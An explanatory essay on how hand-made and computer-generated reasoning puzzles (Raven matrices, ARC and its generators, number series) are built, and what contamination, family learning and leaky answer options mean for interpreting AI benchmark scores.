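# Computer-generated and hand-made reasoning puzzles: variety, memorisation and what AI test scores show

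## Two ways to write a reasoning puzzle, and what a score is meant to show

Reasoning puzzles are short problems in which the solver has to work out something unstated, usually a hidden rule, from a few examples. Psychologists have used them to measure people's intelligence for about a century. AI researchers now give them to models, and the leading companies quote the results when they release a new model. *Hand-curated puzzles* are devised, checked and selected by people, one at a time. Puzzles can also come from a *generator*, a program that samples puzzles and their answers from coded rules and can produce a million of them. The two methods differ in how varied the puzzles are and how easily a model can practise for them, and therefore in what a high score is evidence of.

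### Raven's Progressive Matrices

Many reasoning tests for machines copy a human test, the Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John C. Raven developed with Lionel Penrose in 1936 and published in 1938. The standard booklet has 60 multiple-choice questions in five sets of twelve, and the questions get harder within each set. Each question shows a pattern with a piece missing. The pattern is often a three-by-three grid. For example, the top row might have one, two and three triangles, the middle row one, two and three circles, and the bottom row one square, two squares and a gap. The test taker picks the missing piece (here, three squares) from six to eight candidates. To do this, they must infer the rule behind the pattern, and the hard questions combine several rules about shape, shading, position and number.

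The test needs no reading or writing, so it suits almost anyone. From 1942, every entrant to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how it became a popular benchmark for neural networks. Its sixty problems are orders of magnitude too few to train and test a network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. One set of Raven-style puzzles from 2018 had 1.2 million for training alone. In RAVEN, a smaller but more varied set from 2019, the wrong answers turned out to give away the right one.

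Mitchell has a more basic objection, which would stand even if every generated puzzle were flawless. People do not train extensively for Raven's test, and if they did, it would stop measuring general intelligence. A network that has worked through 42,000 practice puzzles is in a very different position from a conscript in 1942 who saw them cold. (The human test has a mild case of the same trouble. In 1998 its publishers brought out parallel versions because the originals had become too well known.)

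### Items from a template

Test questions, which psychologists call items, are slow to write by hand. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) describe the usual process in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Experts define the trait they want to measure, choose a format and set out the mental steps a solver should need. Trained writers then compose the items one by one. A separate panel checks each item for accuracy and fairness and sends weak ones back, repeatedly if necessary. The items that pass go to a trial group, whose answers show how hard each one is.

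The American education researcher John Bormuth described an alternative in the 1960s, now known as *automatic item generation*, though sustained work on it began only in the 1980s. A specialist writes an *item model*, a template with open slots, and a program fills the slots. *The interactive reading task*, a paper on language testing, gives the very simple example "X + Y = ?", where X and Y can be any whole numbers from 0 to 9. This model produces a hundred items. Psychologists distinguish the features of an item that affect its difficulty (*radicals*) from surface features that don't (*incidentals*). Items with the same radicals and different incidentals are clones.

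Sun, Liu and Luo (2019), in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, built a generator from 18 item models and gave 92 of its items to 466 students. One item model produces series such as 3, 6, 9, 12, 15. The *rule*, the regularity a solver has to find, is "add the same number each time". The *puzzle family* is every series this item model can produce, and 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 is one *instance*. Sun and colleagues capped both the starting number and the step at 5 to keep the arithmetic simple, so if both are whole numbers from 1 to 5, the family has 25 members.

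The test maker partly decides where a family ends. The series 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2, 5/2 follows the same equation, but Sun and colleagues gave fractions a separate item model, and their students found the fraction version much harder.

A *seed* is the number that fixes a generator's random choices. If seed 7 makes the program pick a start of 3 and a step of 3, it will do so every time, on any computer, as long as the program hasn't changed. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn, uses seeds carefully. Its generator may build and discard several candidates before keeping one for a given seed. A program runs through seeds until enough puzzles pass the checks, and the developers record the accepted seeds and the version of the code. Anyone can then rebuild the exact set or choose new seeds to get new puzzles, though these will come from the same families.

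Solvers may find a different rule from the one the designer coded. Sun and colleagues had to drop one generated item, 2, 5, 7, 12, 19, from their analysis for this reason. Its template called for two steps, taking the differences (3, 2, 5, 7) and then noticing that each difference from the third on is the sum of the two before it. But the original numbers follow the same pattern (2 + 5 = 7, 5 + 7 = 12, 7 + 12 = 19). Both routes lead to 31, so a student could get full marks without taking the differences. This happens whenever the second difference equals the starting number, which is one time in five if a program draws the starting values independently from 1 to 5.

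The printed example for another of their templates is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. The differences between the terms are 1, 2, 2, 4. From the third onward, each difference is the product of the previous two, so the next difference is 8 and the coded answer is 19. A reader who recognises the first five prime numbers will write 13.

### The ARC format

The best-known hand-curated puzzles for machines are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet wrote a thousand puzzles and kept some as a *private test set*, hidden from both the public and developers. He wrote them by hand because, he argued, if one master program produced every task, a developer would only have to reverse-engineer that program, which would presumably be simple because somebody had to write it.

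An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. An output with even one wrong cell fails. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test grid, but the current rules allow two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Every task has its own logic, so in principle each one is a family of puzzles with only one published member.

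A random guess is right one time in eight on a Raven question with eight options, but only one time in a billion when the answer is a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours for each cell.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a very simple task in this format from ConceptARC, a set of 480 hand-made tasks, each about one basic concept. In this task, every input is a row of coloured cells and every output is a single cell. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. With invented digits, one demonstration might turn 2 5 8 into 5, and another 4 4 7 4 4 into 7. The new input might then be 1 6 9. Most people would see that the output is the middle colour and answer 6.

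Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the right answer to the real task but a very different rule. It took the values that occur least often and returned the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule also works on the invented rows. It gives 5 for 2 5 8 and 6 for 1 6 9, where every value occurs once, and 7 for 4 4 7 4 4, where 7 occurs least often. It fails on the row 8 2 5, where the middle cell is 2 but the second smallest value is 5. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so "second smallest" has no meaning in the puzzle as designed. A *shortcut* is a feature like this, which yields correct answers without the reasoning the test is meant to require.

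### Three routes to the same score

Suppose a test consists of 100 number series from the 18 templates above, and three AI systems each get 90 right.

The first system's training data included these exact series and their answers. This is called *instance memorisation*, and the overlap between test and training data that makes it possible is called *contamination*. The second system was not trained on the test series, but it was trained on a hundred thousand others from the same generator and has in effect learned to try 18 rules in turn. This is called *family learning*. The system solves new series from that generator easily, but it may fail on 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, where the step alternates between 1 and 2, because none of the 18 templates alternates. The third system had no special training and works out each rule from the numbers in the series.

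The score of 90 alone doesn't distinguish these three systems, but changing the test should. If the puzzles are generated with a new seed, the first system's score should collapse while the other two hold steady. The second system's score should also fall if the puzzles use a new rule. Real models are presumably mixtures, strong on puzzle families they have practised and with a limited ability to solve unfamiliar ones, so their drops will be partial and harder to interpret.

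People show a similar pattern. Sommer and Arendasy, citing several meta-analyses, report that people who retake an identical test gain about 0.4 standard deviations, while those who take an alternate version gain a little over 0.2. But when the alternate items differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. So people seem to benefit mostly from learning how that kind of item works, and only a little from remembering particular answers. The gains do not carry over to general ability, and the favoured explanation is that practice refines strategies for one type of task. A machine can store answers far more easily than a person can, so the balance between memorising particular items and learning a family of items could be quite different for machines.

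*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines slightly differently. It separates memorisation (near-exact recall of a text) from what it calls comprehension (learned associations that survive rewording) and from reasoning, which it defines as a step-by-step search where each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what came before. In its example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by something closer to habit. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it explains why the same question can test different things in different models. The paper's distinction concerns how a system reaches an answer, while the one between instances, families and new rules concerns how far its success extends. A problem from a familiar family can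 still take many steps, as long division does.

Chollet distinguishes *local generalisation*, which means coping with new examples of a known kind of task, from *broad generalisation*, which means coping with tasks that neither the system nor its developer foresaw. Chollet also points out that a lookup table that returns the stored answer to the nearest known question can "solve" any task for which training data is unlimited. A generator supplies unlimited training data, so there is strong reason to distrust high scores from systems trained on a test's own generator. This objection doesn't apply to a system that never had access to such a generator.

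*Construct validity* is psychologists' term for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Sun and colleagues checked the construct validity of their number-series test by adding five Raven questions. Students who did well on the number series tended to do well on the Raven questions too, with a correlation of 0.70 after correction for measurement error, so the two tests share about half their variance. That is decent evidence for people, but it depends on the students having been more or less unpractised at both tests. The correlation might not hold for a machine that had trained heavily on one of them.

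Mitchell describes a program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in Raven's standard test, a score that would mark a person as a strong reasoner. But people had already divided the images into objects, and the programmers had supplied the list of attributes, relations and changes to look for, so people had done some of the reasoning behind the score. ARC's unseen tasks are meant to rule this out, but Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had yet established ARC's validity either.

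One way to check what a score shows is to ask solvers for their rules as well as their answers, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got 75.6% of the output grids right when it received the tasks as text and could run Python code. People, who saw the tasks as pictures, got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about another 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on wrong or unintended rules, the gap would nearly disappear, but that seems unlikely because a vague or blank reply is weak evidence that someone used such a rule.

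Using an unintended rule is different from memorisation. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the digits, which fits the examples but isn't the intended rule about the middle. It may well have worked out a rule it had never seen before.

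## How a generator makes puzzles, and where its variety ends

### From random numbers to a finished puzzle

A generator makes random choices within limits that a programmer has set, works out the answer, and throws away puzzles that break a requirement. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) prints the whole program for one ARC puzzle. In that puzzle, the input shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15-by-15 cyan grid. In the output, every rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow.

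A generator that covers several rules first picks one at random or takes the user's choice, but this program has only one rule, so it starts with the surface details. It draws a random width and height between 2 and 7 cells for each rectangle, and then a position. If two rectangles collide, it draws all of them again. It then tries to cut a hole in each. A rectangle only two cells wide stays solid, because a hole needs pink on both sides. If the holes add up to fewer than six cells, the program discards the layout and starts over, presumably because a puzzle with hardly any holes wouldn't show what to do with them.

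The program still has the coordinates of every rectangle and hole, so it can paint the input grid and the output grid, which is the answer, together. It doesn't have to find the rectangles in a finished picture, as a solver does, and Moffitt found most generators easier to write than the corresponding solutions. Other generators produce the input first and then apply the rule to it. A few start from the output and run the rule backwards when that is simpler to code.

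The collision check is more likely to reject large rectangles and the hole check small ones, so the puzzles that remain are not a fair sample of the ones the program draws.

*ArgGYM* searches for acceptable seeds separately for each combination of task, level and settings. It has 12 tasks, 15 levels, and two settings, each with two options, that govern which of two conflicting arguments wins. This gives 12 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 720 combinations. The program has to find two acceptable puzzles for each, or 1,440 in all. It stops if it reaches a fixed limit first, and it records how many candidates the generator rejected.

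Some of its checks guard against shortcuts. In one task, a model must decide whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided. The checks require all three answers to occur in every puzzle and limit how far one can outnumber the others, so a model gains little by repeating the most common answer.

ArgGYM's developers kept PyArg, the package that computes the answers, at version 2.0.2 so that the recorded seeds would stay usable. They also ran 11,400 sets of arguments through a second program, which agreed with PyArg on the status of every claim. But PyArg treats two rules with the same content and different names as one rule, while the second program treats them as separate. This difference changed the intermediate steps in 380 cases but none of the stored answers. The developers screened 17,640 model answers, and the difference would have changed three of them from wrong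 to right.

### Turning ARC puzzles into programs

An ARC task has only a handful of examples, each a pair of input and output grids, which is far too few for most machine learning methods. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, supplied more by writing a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, a collection called RE-ARC. Each generator can produce at least 10,000 unique examples of its task, and most can produce vastly more. The median generator has 40 lines of code, and for the median task the software produces about 1,000 checked examples a second.

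Hodel deliberately made the generated examples more varied than the originals. If every published example of a task has three objects but the rule would work for any number, the generator varies the number. It also varies grid size and colours, within ARC's limits of 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

Nobody can check millions of grids by eye, so each generator has a *verifier*, a second program that takes an input grid and applies the rule to it. Hodel keeps a generated example only if the verifier produces the same output. The verifiers also reproduce the outputs of the original examples in all but 11 tasks. In five of the 11, the original examples had bugs or Hodel had slightly changed the rule, and in each of the other six, the verifier fails on one example.

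Checking that the generator and verifier agree catches coding errors, but both programs rely on one person's interpretation of the rule. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any new example within three guesses, but concedes that nothing guarantees this.

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this kind of check can miss. The researchers had AI agents write generators for logic puzzles and examined 100 candidate families. Independently written solver programs, which had access to the data behind each puzzle, agreed on the answers in 93 families. The researchers then gave five other agents only the text of the puzzle, and at least three of the five reached the agreed answer in just 55 families. Some of the failures were probably good puzzles that were too hard for the agents, but many were broken.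 The paper's breakdown of 44 failed families lists 22 with programming errors, 19 that were mostly unsolvable and 3 that were ambiguous.

ARC-GEN covers the same 400 tasks as RE-ARC but takes nearly the opposite approach. Moffitt kept the sizes, colours and numbers of objects close to the originals, and worked out by hand the settings that make each generator reproduce every published example exactly. Reproducing the examples rules out a generator narrower than the real task. For instance, a program that drew only solid rectangles would be easier to write, but it could not recreate the published puzzle with the yellow holes.

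RE-ARC's version of the same puzzle varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. Software written for the original puzzles can fail on these variations. BARC, another ARC project, includes solution programs for 108 of the tasks. Moffitt found that all 108 worked on ARC-GEN's examples, but only 4 worked on RE-ARC's.

RE-ARC's examples aren't necessarily wrong. A program that looks for pink cells solves the published puzzle but fails when the rectangles are red. Every rectangle in the published examples is pink, so we can't tell from them whether the program has the wrong rule or pink is part of the rule. ARC-GEN is better for making fresh versions of the original test, and RE-ARC is better for testing how well a solution generalises.

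Google, where Moffitt works, used ARC-GEN in a 2025 contest for the shortest programs that solve each ARC task. If the organisers had checked entries against only the published examples, an entrant could have submitted a program that stored the answers. They tested entries on hundreds of examples per task, 100,000 in total, so a program that stored the answers would be far too long to win.

### When the examples don't settle the rule

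RE-ARC and ARC-GEN produce single examples, but the demonstrations in an ARC puzzle must together reveal the rule. In one task discussed in *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026), some objects measure 3 by 3 cells and others 5 by 5, and a different transformation applies to each size.

Suppose a program makes puzzles with three demonstrations, and for each grid it flips a coin to choose which of two sizes all the objects will be. One time in eight, no demonstration will show the size used in the test grid, and the solver can only guess. Every pair of grids in such a puzzle is correct, so a verifier that checks one pair at a time will pass them all.

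ARC-TGI is a collection of 461 generators that deal with this problem. They cover 180 tasks from Mini-ARC (a simplified version on 5-by-5 grids), 215 from the original ARC and 66 from ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 successor. Each generator has three stages:

- `create_input` draws a random input grid.
- `transform_input` applies the rule to that grid, with no randomness.
- `create_grids` assembles the demonstrations and the test into a puzzle, and draws again until the set as a whole meets the task's requirements.

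For the task with two sizes, `create_grids` requires at least one demonstration of each size. It can also reject puzzles where a colour appears only in the test grid or a trivial rule such as "copy the input" happens to fit.

Lehmann and colleagues distinguish between details that vary from grid to grid and details that stay the same throughout a puzzle. In one original ARC task, coloured bars stack up at the bottom of the grid and line up on the right. Their generator chooses top or bottom, and left or right, once per puzzle. This gives four versions, and the solver has to work out from the demonstrations which one applies. A model that had memorised "bottom right" from the published task would fail on the other three.

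This work took people 14 months, even though AI models drafted much of the code. The models' code worked on the first try in 40% of cases and within several prompts in 65%. People wrote part of the code themselves for the remaining 35%. They also checked many sample puzzles from every generator and fixed the problems they found. A computer can now make a new puzzle from an existing family in a fraction of a second, but adding a new family can still take a lot of human work.

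### Counting rules instead of puzzles

A simple generator of Raven-style puzzles might have three attributes, say shape, size and colour, each following one of four rules. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of rules. If the program draws a million puzzles, it still uses only those 64 combinations, each about 15,600 times.

A model will meet all of them quickly. If every puzzle draws its combination uniformly at random, the chance that a given combination is still missing after 1,000 training puzzles is

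(63/64)^1000 ≈ 0.00000014,

or about 1.4 in 10 million. On average, about 300 puzzles are enough to show all 64. So if a developer splits the million puzzles at random into a training set and a test set, the test will be full of new puzzles and have no new combinations.

A solver doesn't need to learn all 64 combinations separately, either. It only needs to handle the 12 pairings of a rule with an attribute, which it can combine as needed. Chollet's objection that a developer could reverse-engineer a master program is very strong in a case like this.

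To test a model on unfamiliar rules, researchers have to keep some rules out of the training set. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) did this in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, using a corrected version of RAVEN, which has four rules and five attributes (position, number, shape, size and colour). A rule can keep an attribute constant along a row, change it in regular steps, compute the third value from the first two, or arrange the same three values in each row. In one experiment, shape was always constant in the training puzzles and always followed one of the other three rules in the test puzzles. The training puzzles still applied those three rules to other attributes, such as colour.

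DRNet, which did best on the ordinary puzzles, fell from 90.9% to 44.3%. The best of the 13 networks scored 49.5%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight options. The networks could evidently apply "changes in regular steps" to colour but not to shape. Splitting the puzzles randomly into training and test sets, as is usual, would have hidden this weakness. These are small networks trained only on puzzles of this type, so large language models may transfer rules better.

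More puzzles from one generator add variety *within* a family, and more generators add variety *across* families, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. The advertised size of a dataset usually measures the former:

| Collection | Puzzles or examples | Families | Average per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffitt's ready-made ARC-GEN set | 100,000 | 400 | 250 |
| Lehmann and colleagues' sample from ARC-TGI | 23,050 | 461 | 50 |
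| Liu and colleagues, starting set | 5,718 | 400 | 14 |
| Liu and colleagues, expanded set | 21,389 | 953 | 22 |
| *ArgGYM* | 1,440 | 12 | 120 |

The expanded set from Liu and colleagues is about a fifth the size of the ARC-GEN set but has more than twice as many families. This comparison is approximate because projects define a family somewhat differently. The number of families can also grow while the advertised number of examples stays the same. Google's *ARC-GEN* (2025) software gained generators for another 500 tasks, from ARC-AGI-2, in March 2026, but the ready-made set of 100,000 examples covers only the original 400.

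Size says little about how complicated the puzzles are, either. PGM, the Raven-style set from 2018, comes in eight versions of 1.42 million puzzles each, about 20 times as many as RAVEN's 70,000. Yet its puzzles have 1.37 rules each on average, according to *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), against 6.29 in RAVEN. (RAVEN counts "stays constant" as a rule, which raises its figure.)

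Test results suggest that a puzzle's family affects whether a model solves it much more than the particular puzzle does. Lehmann and colleagues drew 50 puzzles from each of 200 ARC-TGI generators. Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 21% of them overall, but more than 80% of those from 16 generators and none from 52. For 49 of those 52, the original ARC task had also gone unsolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, solved about half the puzzles, and the generators' order of difficulty was similar.

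These 10,000 puzzles therefore give much less information about unfamiliar rules than 10,000 independent puzzles would. If they were independent, the standard error on a score of 21% would be about 0.4 percentage points. If a model solved either all 50 puzzles from a generator or none, the standard error would be about 2.9 points, the same as for a test of 200 puzzles. The real standard error must be between the two.

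Training on a generator's puzzles also helps more with new puzzles from that generator than with puzzles that follow other rules. Lehmann and colleagues trained three small models further on puzzles from the 200 generators. On new puzzles from the same generators, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6% to 17% and Phi-4 from 8% to 16%, although Qwen3-8B fell from 9% to 6%. On ARC's public evaluation tasks, most of which have other rules, the trained Llama scored about 5% and the trained Phi-4 about 8%. The evaluation tasks are harder, which may explain part of that gap.

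Liu and colleagues use AI agents to try to make new rules as cheaply as new puzzles. The agents start from existing generators, write new ones with different rules, then test and repair them, at an average cost of $1.18 per accepted puzzle family. Two rounds increased the collection from 400 families to 953.

To test whether the new families were useful, they trained one copy of a small model on 236 of the original puzzles and another on 236 counterparts from the new families. The second copy scored about 0.8 points higher on logic benchmarks and 1.2 points higher on mathematics. In a larger comparison, with nearly 8,800 puzzles on each side from another collection, the new families raised scores by 5.5 points on a broad set of reasoning tasks but lowered them by 0.9 on one mathematics benchmark.

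The amount of data was equal, so it can't explain these gains. Variety may not explain them either. In the smaller comparison, the new puzzles were variants of the old ones, so the two sets may well have had similar numbers of families. The new generators also contain more loops and branches, and their puzzles may simply be better exercises.

The method needs working generators to start from, and Liu and colleagues say that the families it rejects tend to be the harder ones. So although the collection can grow well beyond what its human authors coded, it leans towards rules that current AI agents can program and solve.

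### Harder rules and bigger puzzles

Most generators have a difficulty setting, which usually controls how much a puzzle contains. RE-ARC's generators accept an interval between 0 and 1 that restricts their random choices. If a grid can be 1 to 30 cells tall, the interval from 1/3 to 1 allows heights from 10 to 30. If a puzzle can have two to five objects, the interval from 0 to 1/2 allows two or three. Higher intervals give bigger grids with more colours and objects, which Hodel expects to be generally harder.

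Hodel calls this control somewhat "brittle". The settings interfere with each other, because a grid can't hold both the largest possible objects and the largest possible number of them. A narrow interval may also contain no whole number to choose.

Hodel therefore suggests sorting examples by difficulty after generating them, and offers two measures for the purpose. One is the average of the random numbers that went into an example. Hodel describes it as "heavily flawed", because numbers from failed attempts still count, and because the number that sets how many objects there are weighs no more than the one that sets the size of a single object. The other measure is

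(P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) / 3,

where P is the number of cells, S the number of colours and O the number of objects, meaning connected patches of one colour. Two full grids of 30 by 30 have 1,800 cells, so P apparently covers input and output together, and each of the three terms has a maximum of 1. Hodel presents both measures mainly as inspiration, and advises researchers to devise their own to suit their experiments.

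The formula has no term for the rule. For a 3-by-3 grid with nine different colours and the rule "flip it left to right", P is 18, S is 9 and O is 18, which gives a difficulty of 0.64. A pair of 30-by-30 grids with three colours and 40 objects gets 0.44, even if its rule would take a clever person an hour to find.

*REASONING GYM* (2025), a large collection of generators for training AI models, has easier and harder settings for most of its puzzles. The settings differ mostly in puzzle size. Shortest-path grids have 5 to 8 rows in the easier setting and 25 to 50 in the harder one. Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues which person has which house or pet, go from four people to five. Puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, go from two speakers to three. Their harder setting also raises the limits on the depth and width of the speakers' statements,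 which changes the logic a little.

Making puzzles larger can lower scores. *Agentick* (2026) tests AI agents on 37 tasks in simulated worlds, such as rooms where the agent must find keys to open doors. Its harder levels have bigger grids and more objects, and some have tighter step limits. Four agents succeeded 55% of the time on average at the easiest level and 17% at the hardest. Because several things change between levels, these averages can't show which change caused the drop.

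The human Raven test relies more on the rules. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) describes the test's later sets as using more abstract relations, and more of them per item. MatrixDeveloper, a generator for testing people, also relies on its rules. The test maker can switch each of its six rules on or off, which allows at most 63 combinations. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, a study that used MatrixDeveloper, classes the colour, shape and number of symbols as incidental features that do not affect difficulty.

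Hodel treats the number of objects as a source of difficulty, while the psychologists treat the number of symbols as irrelevant. Both may be right for their own puzzles. A person can probably take in three symbols in a cell about as easily as two, but a solver tracking 40 objects across a large grid has many more chances to make a mistake.

Even when a generator varies the rules, a programmer can't simply choose how hard the puzzles will be. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, a tutorial for another generator of this kind, says that nobody can specify precisely in advance how hard a rule or combination of rules will be. ArgGYM's developers similarly say that their 15 levels add structure but are not guaranteed to get steadily harder.

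In their task about justified, overruled and undecided claims, models made more mistakes on claims that took a long chain of steps to settle and on claims that were undecided. The number of claims in the question was not associated with errors. A long chain may consist of the same few kinds of step as a short one, so a model that fails on it may have every rule it needs but apply them incorrectly.

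## How wrong answers can give away the right one

A solver has to draw the answer to an ARC puzzle from scratch. A Raven-style puzzle comes with a list of options, usually eight, so its generator has to produce seven wrong answers as well. If the wrong answers differ from the right one in some systematic way, a model can learn to spot the right answer without looking at the matrix.

In RAVEN, the 2019 set, the wrong answers could give away the right one. Its 70,000 puzzles come in seven layouts, in which each panel holds a single object, a small grid of objects, or two parts placed side by side, one above the other or one inside the other. Two groups of researchers later released repaired versions, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. I-RAVEN removes what Małkiński and Mańdziuk call a bias in the answer panels. RAVEN-FAIR aims to remove a bias in how the program made the seven wrong answers (Pekar, Benny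 and Wolf, 2020, *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*).

### Finding the answer by majority vote

It is easy to build a giveaway into the options by accident. Suppose the right answer is a small red circle, and the generator makes each wrong answer by changing one attribute of it:

- Three change the size, giving a medium, a large and a huge red circle.
- Two change the colour, giving a small blue circle and a small green one.
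- Two change the shape, giving a small red square and a small red triangle.

Five of the eight options are small, six are red and six are circles. Anyone who picks the most common size, colour and shape gets the small red circle without looking at the matrix. With eight different options made this way, picking the most common values fails only if all seven wrong answers change the same attribute, because each value of that attribute then appears once and none is the most common.

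Exam writers have long known about this. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues, 2010), a guide for medical schools, calls it the "convergence strategy". Its example question asks what kind of immunity the oral polio vaccine produces. Three of the five options include the word "active", three include "artificial" and four include "acquired". The right answer is "active, artificial, acquired", so a student who knows nothing about vaccines can get the mark by choosing the option whose words appear most often.

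Test designers have a good reason to use near misses, though. If no wrong answer differs from the right one only in colour, a solver can ignore the colour rule and still find the right answer. In I-RAVEN-Mesh, a version of I-RAVEN with a pattern of lines drawn over each panel, Małkiński and Mańdziuk made sure that at least one wrong answer differs from the right one only in its lines, so that a solver can't skip the rule for the lines.

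In *TACIT Benchmark*, Medeiros (2026) makes every wrong answer a near miss and presents this as protection against shortcuts. Each matrix puzzle has four wrong answers, made by changing the shape, colour, rotation or number of the objects in the right one. The program cycles through these kinds of change, so presumably each wrong answer changes a different attribute. If so, the right value of each attribute appears in at least four of the five options, and choosing the most common value of each would give the right answer every time. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result. It doesn't apply to the benchmark's other track, where the model has to draw the missing panel.

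The right answer stands out when every wrong answer is a near miss of it but the wrong answers resemble each other less. One fix is to take the right value and one wrong value for each of three attributes, and use all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as the options. For example, the options might be small or large, red or blue, and circles or squares. Each value appears in four options, so the vote is a tie. Every option, including the right answer, has a near miss for each attribute.

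Even a balanced set can give away the answer if some values are more likely to be right than others. In a puzzle where the number of shapes rises along each row, the missing panel comes last in its row, so it tends to hold many shapes. If each row has three different numbers from 0 to 9, with every rising triple equally likely, the last number averages 7.25. If the generator then draws a wrong number at random from the other nine, the larger of the two will be right about 81% of the time (7.25/9).

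### Hiding the question

Designers can't anticipate every such leak, but they can test for leaks by showing a model only the answer options. With eight options, it should be right 12.5% of the time. If it does reliably better, something in the options is giving the answer away.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, ran this check on PGM, the Raven-style set they built at DeepMind. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the options alone, and it scored 22.4%. The same kind of network scored 42.0% when it was also given the matrix. WReN, a network they designed to compare panels, scored 62.6%.

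So PGM's answer options do give away something about the right answer, but too little to explain the best result. The effect matters more for the weaker networks. The simplest one scored 33.0% when it could see the whole puzzle, 20.5 points better than guessing, and the options alone account for 9.9 of those points.

How much the wrong answers reveal depends on the rule. Among puzzles with one rule, the blind network got 30.1% right when the rule was OR, where the third panel contains everything in the first two. Perhaps the right answer tends to look fuller than the others, but Barrett and colleagues don't explain the result. The network got only 15.7% right on progressions, where a value rises along the row or column, so the wrong answers in PGM seem to reveal little about those.

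An answers-only test can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. When Barrett and colleagues trained the blind network to name each puzzle's rules as well as choose an answer, its score fell to 13.5%, barely above chance. The options had not changed, so the clues were still there, but the network had failed to learn them.

The same thing happens with language models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. Given only the options, it scored 23%. After they trained it on sets of options without the questions, it scored 41%. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions are about images, a model trained this way scored 51% without seeing the image or the question. Random guessing would score 10% on both tests.

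Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers don't show that a model uses the leak when it can see the question. A model that can work out the answer properly may not need clues in the options.

A good answers-only score doesn't always come from a simple shortcut. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, prompted four language models with only the options from three tests, and the models beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which takes some reasoning. This didn't fully explain their scores, and Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorisation alone did. Inferring the question seems a weaker explanation for Raven-style puzzles, since it is hard to see how anyone could reconstruct eight unseen panels from the options.

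### Repairs that still leak

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the right answer was often the odd one out, which is the opposite giveaway to a majority vote. Its developers explain in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that they first designed the test for models to answer in their own words, and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help with grading. When these answers became multiple-choice options, several of the wrong ones often resembled each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

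The developers responded with a version that has only one wrong answer per question, so there is no odd one out. Chandak and colleagues then trained a model on these answer pairs, and it picked the right answer 83% of the time without being given the question, compared with 50% for guessing.

Something similar happened with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Other researchers had selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did less well when prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original. The cleaning had apparently removed clues that models can use without this training, but left many that a model can learn to use.

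Adding more options doesn't necessarily stop wrong answers from giving away the right one. MMLU-Pro expanded an older test, MMLU, from four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong answers. This lowered the score expected from random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the answers-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models are easier to tell apart from right ones.

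The surest fix is to remove the options. Pekar and colleagues built a network that draws the missing panel of a matrix without seeing any candidates. This makes grading harder because more than one drawing can be correct. If the only rule is about the number of shapes, three circles and three stars can both be right, but comparing each drawing with a stored picture would mark one of them wrong. Pekar and colleagues instead used other networks and human judges to grade the drawings.

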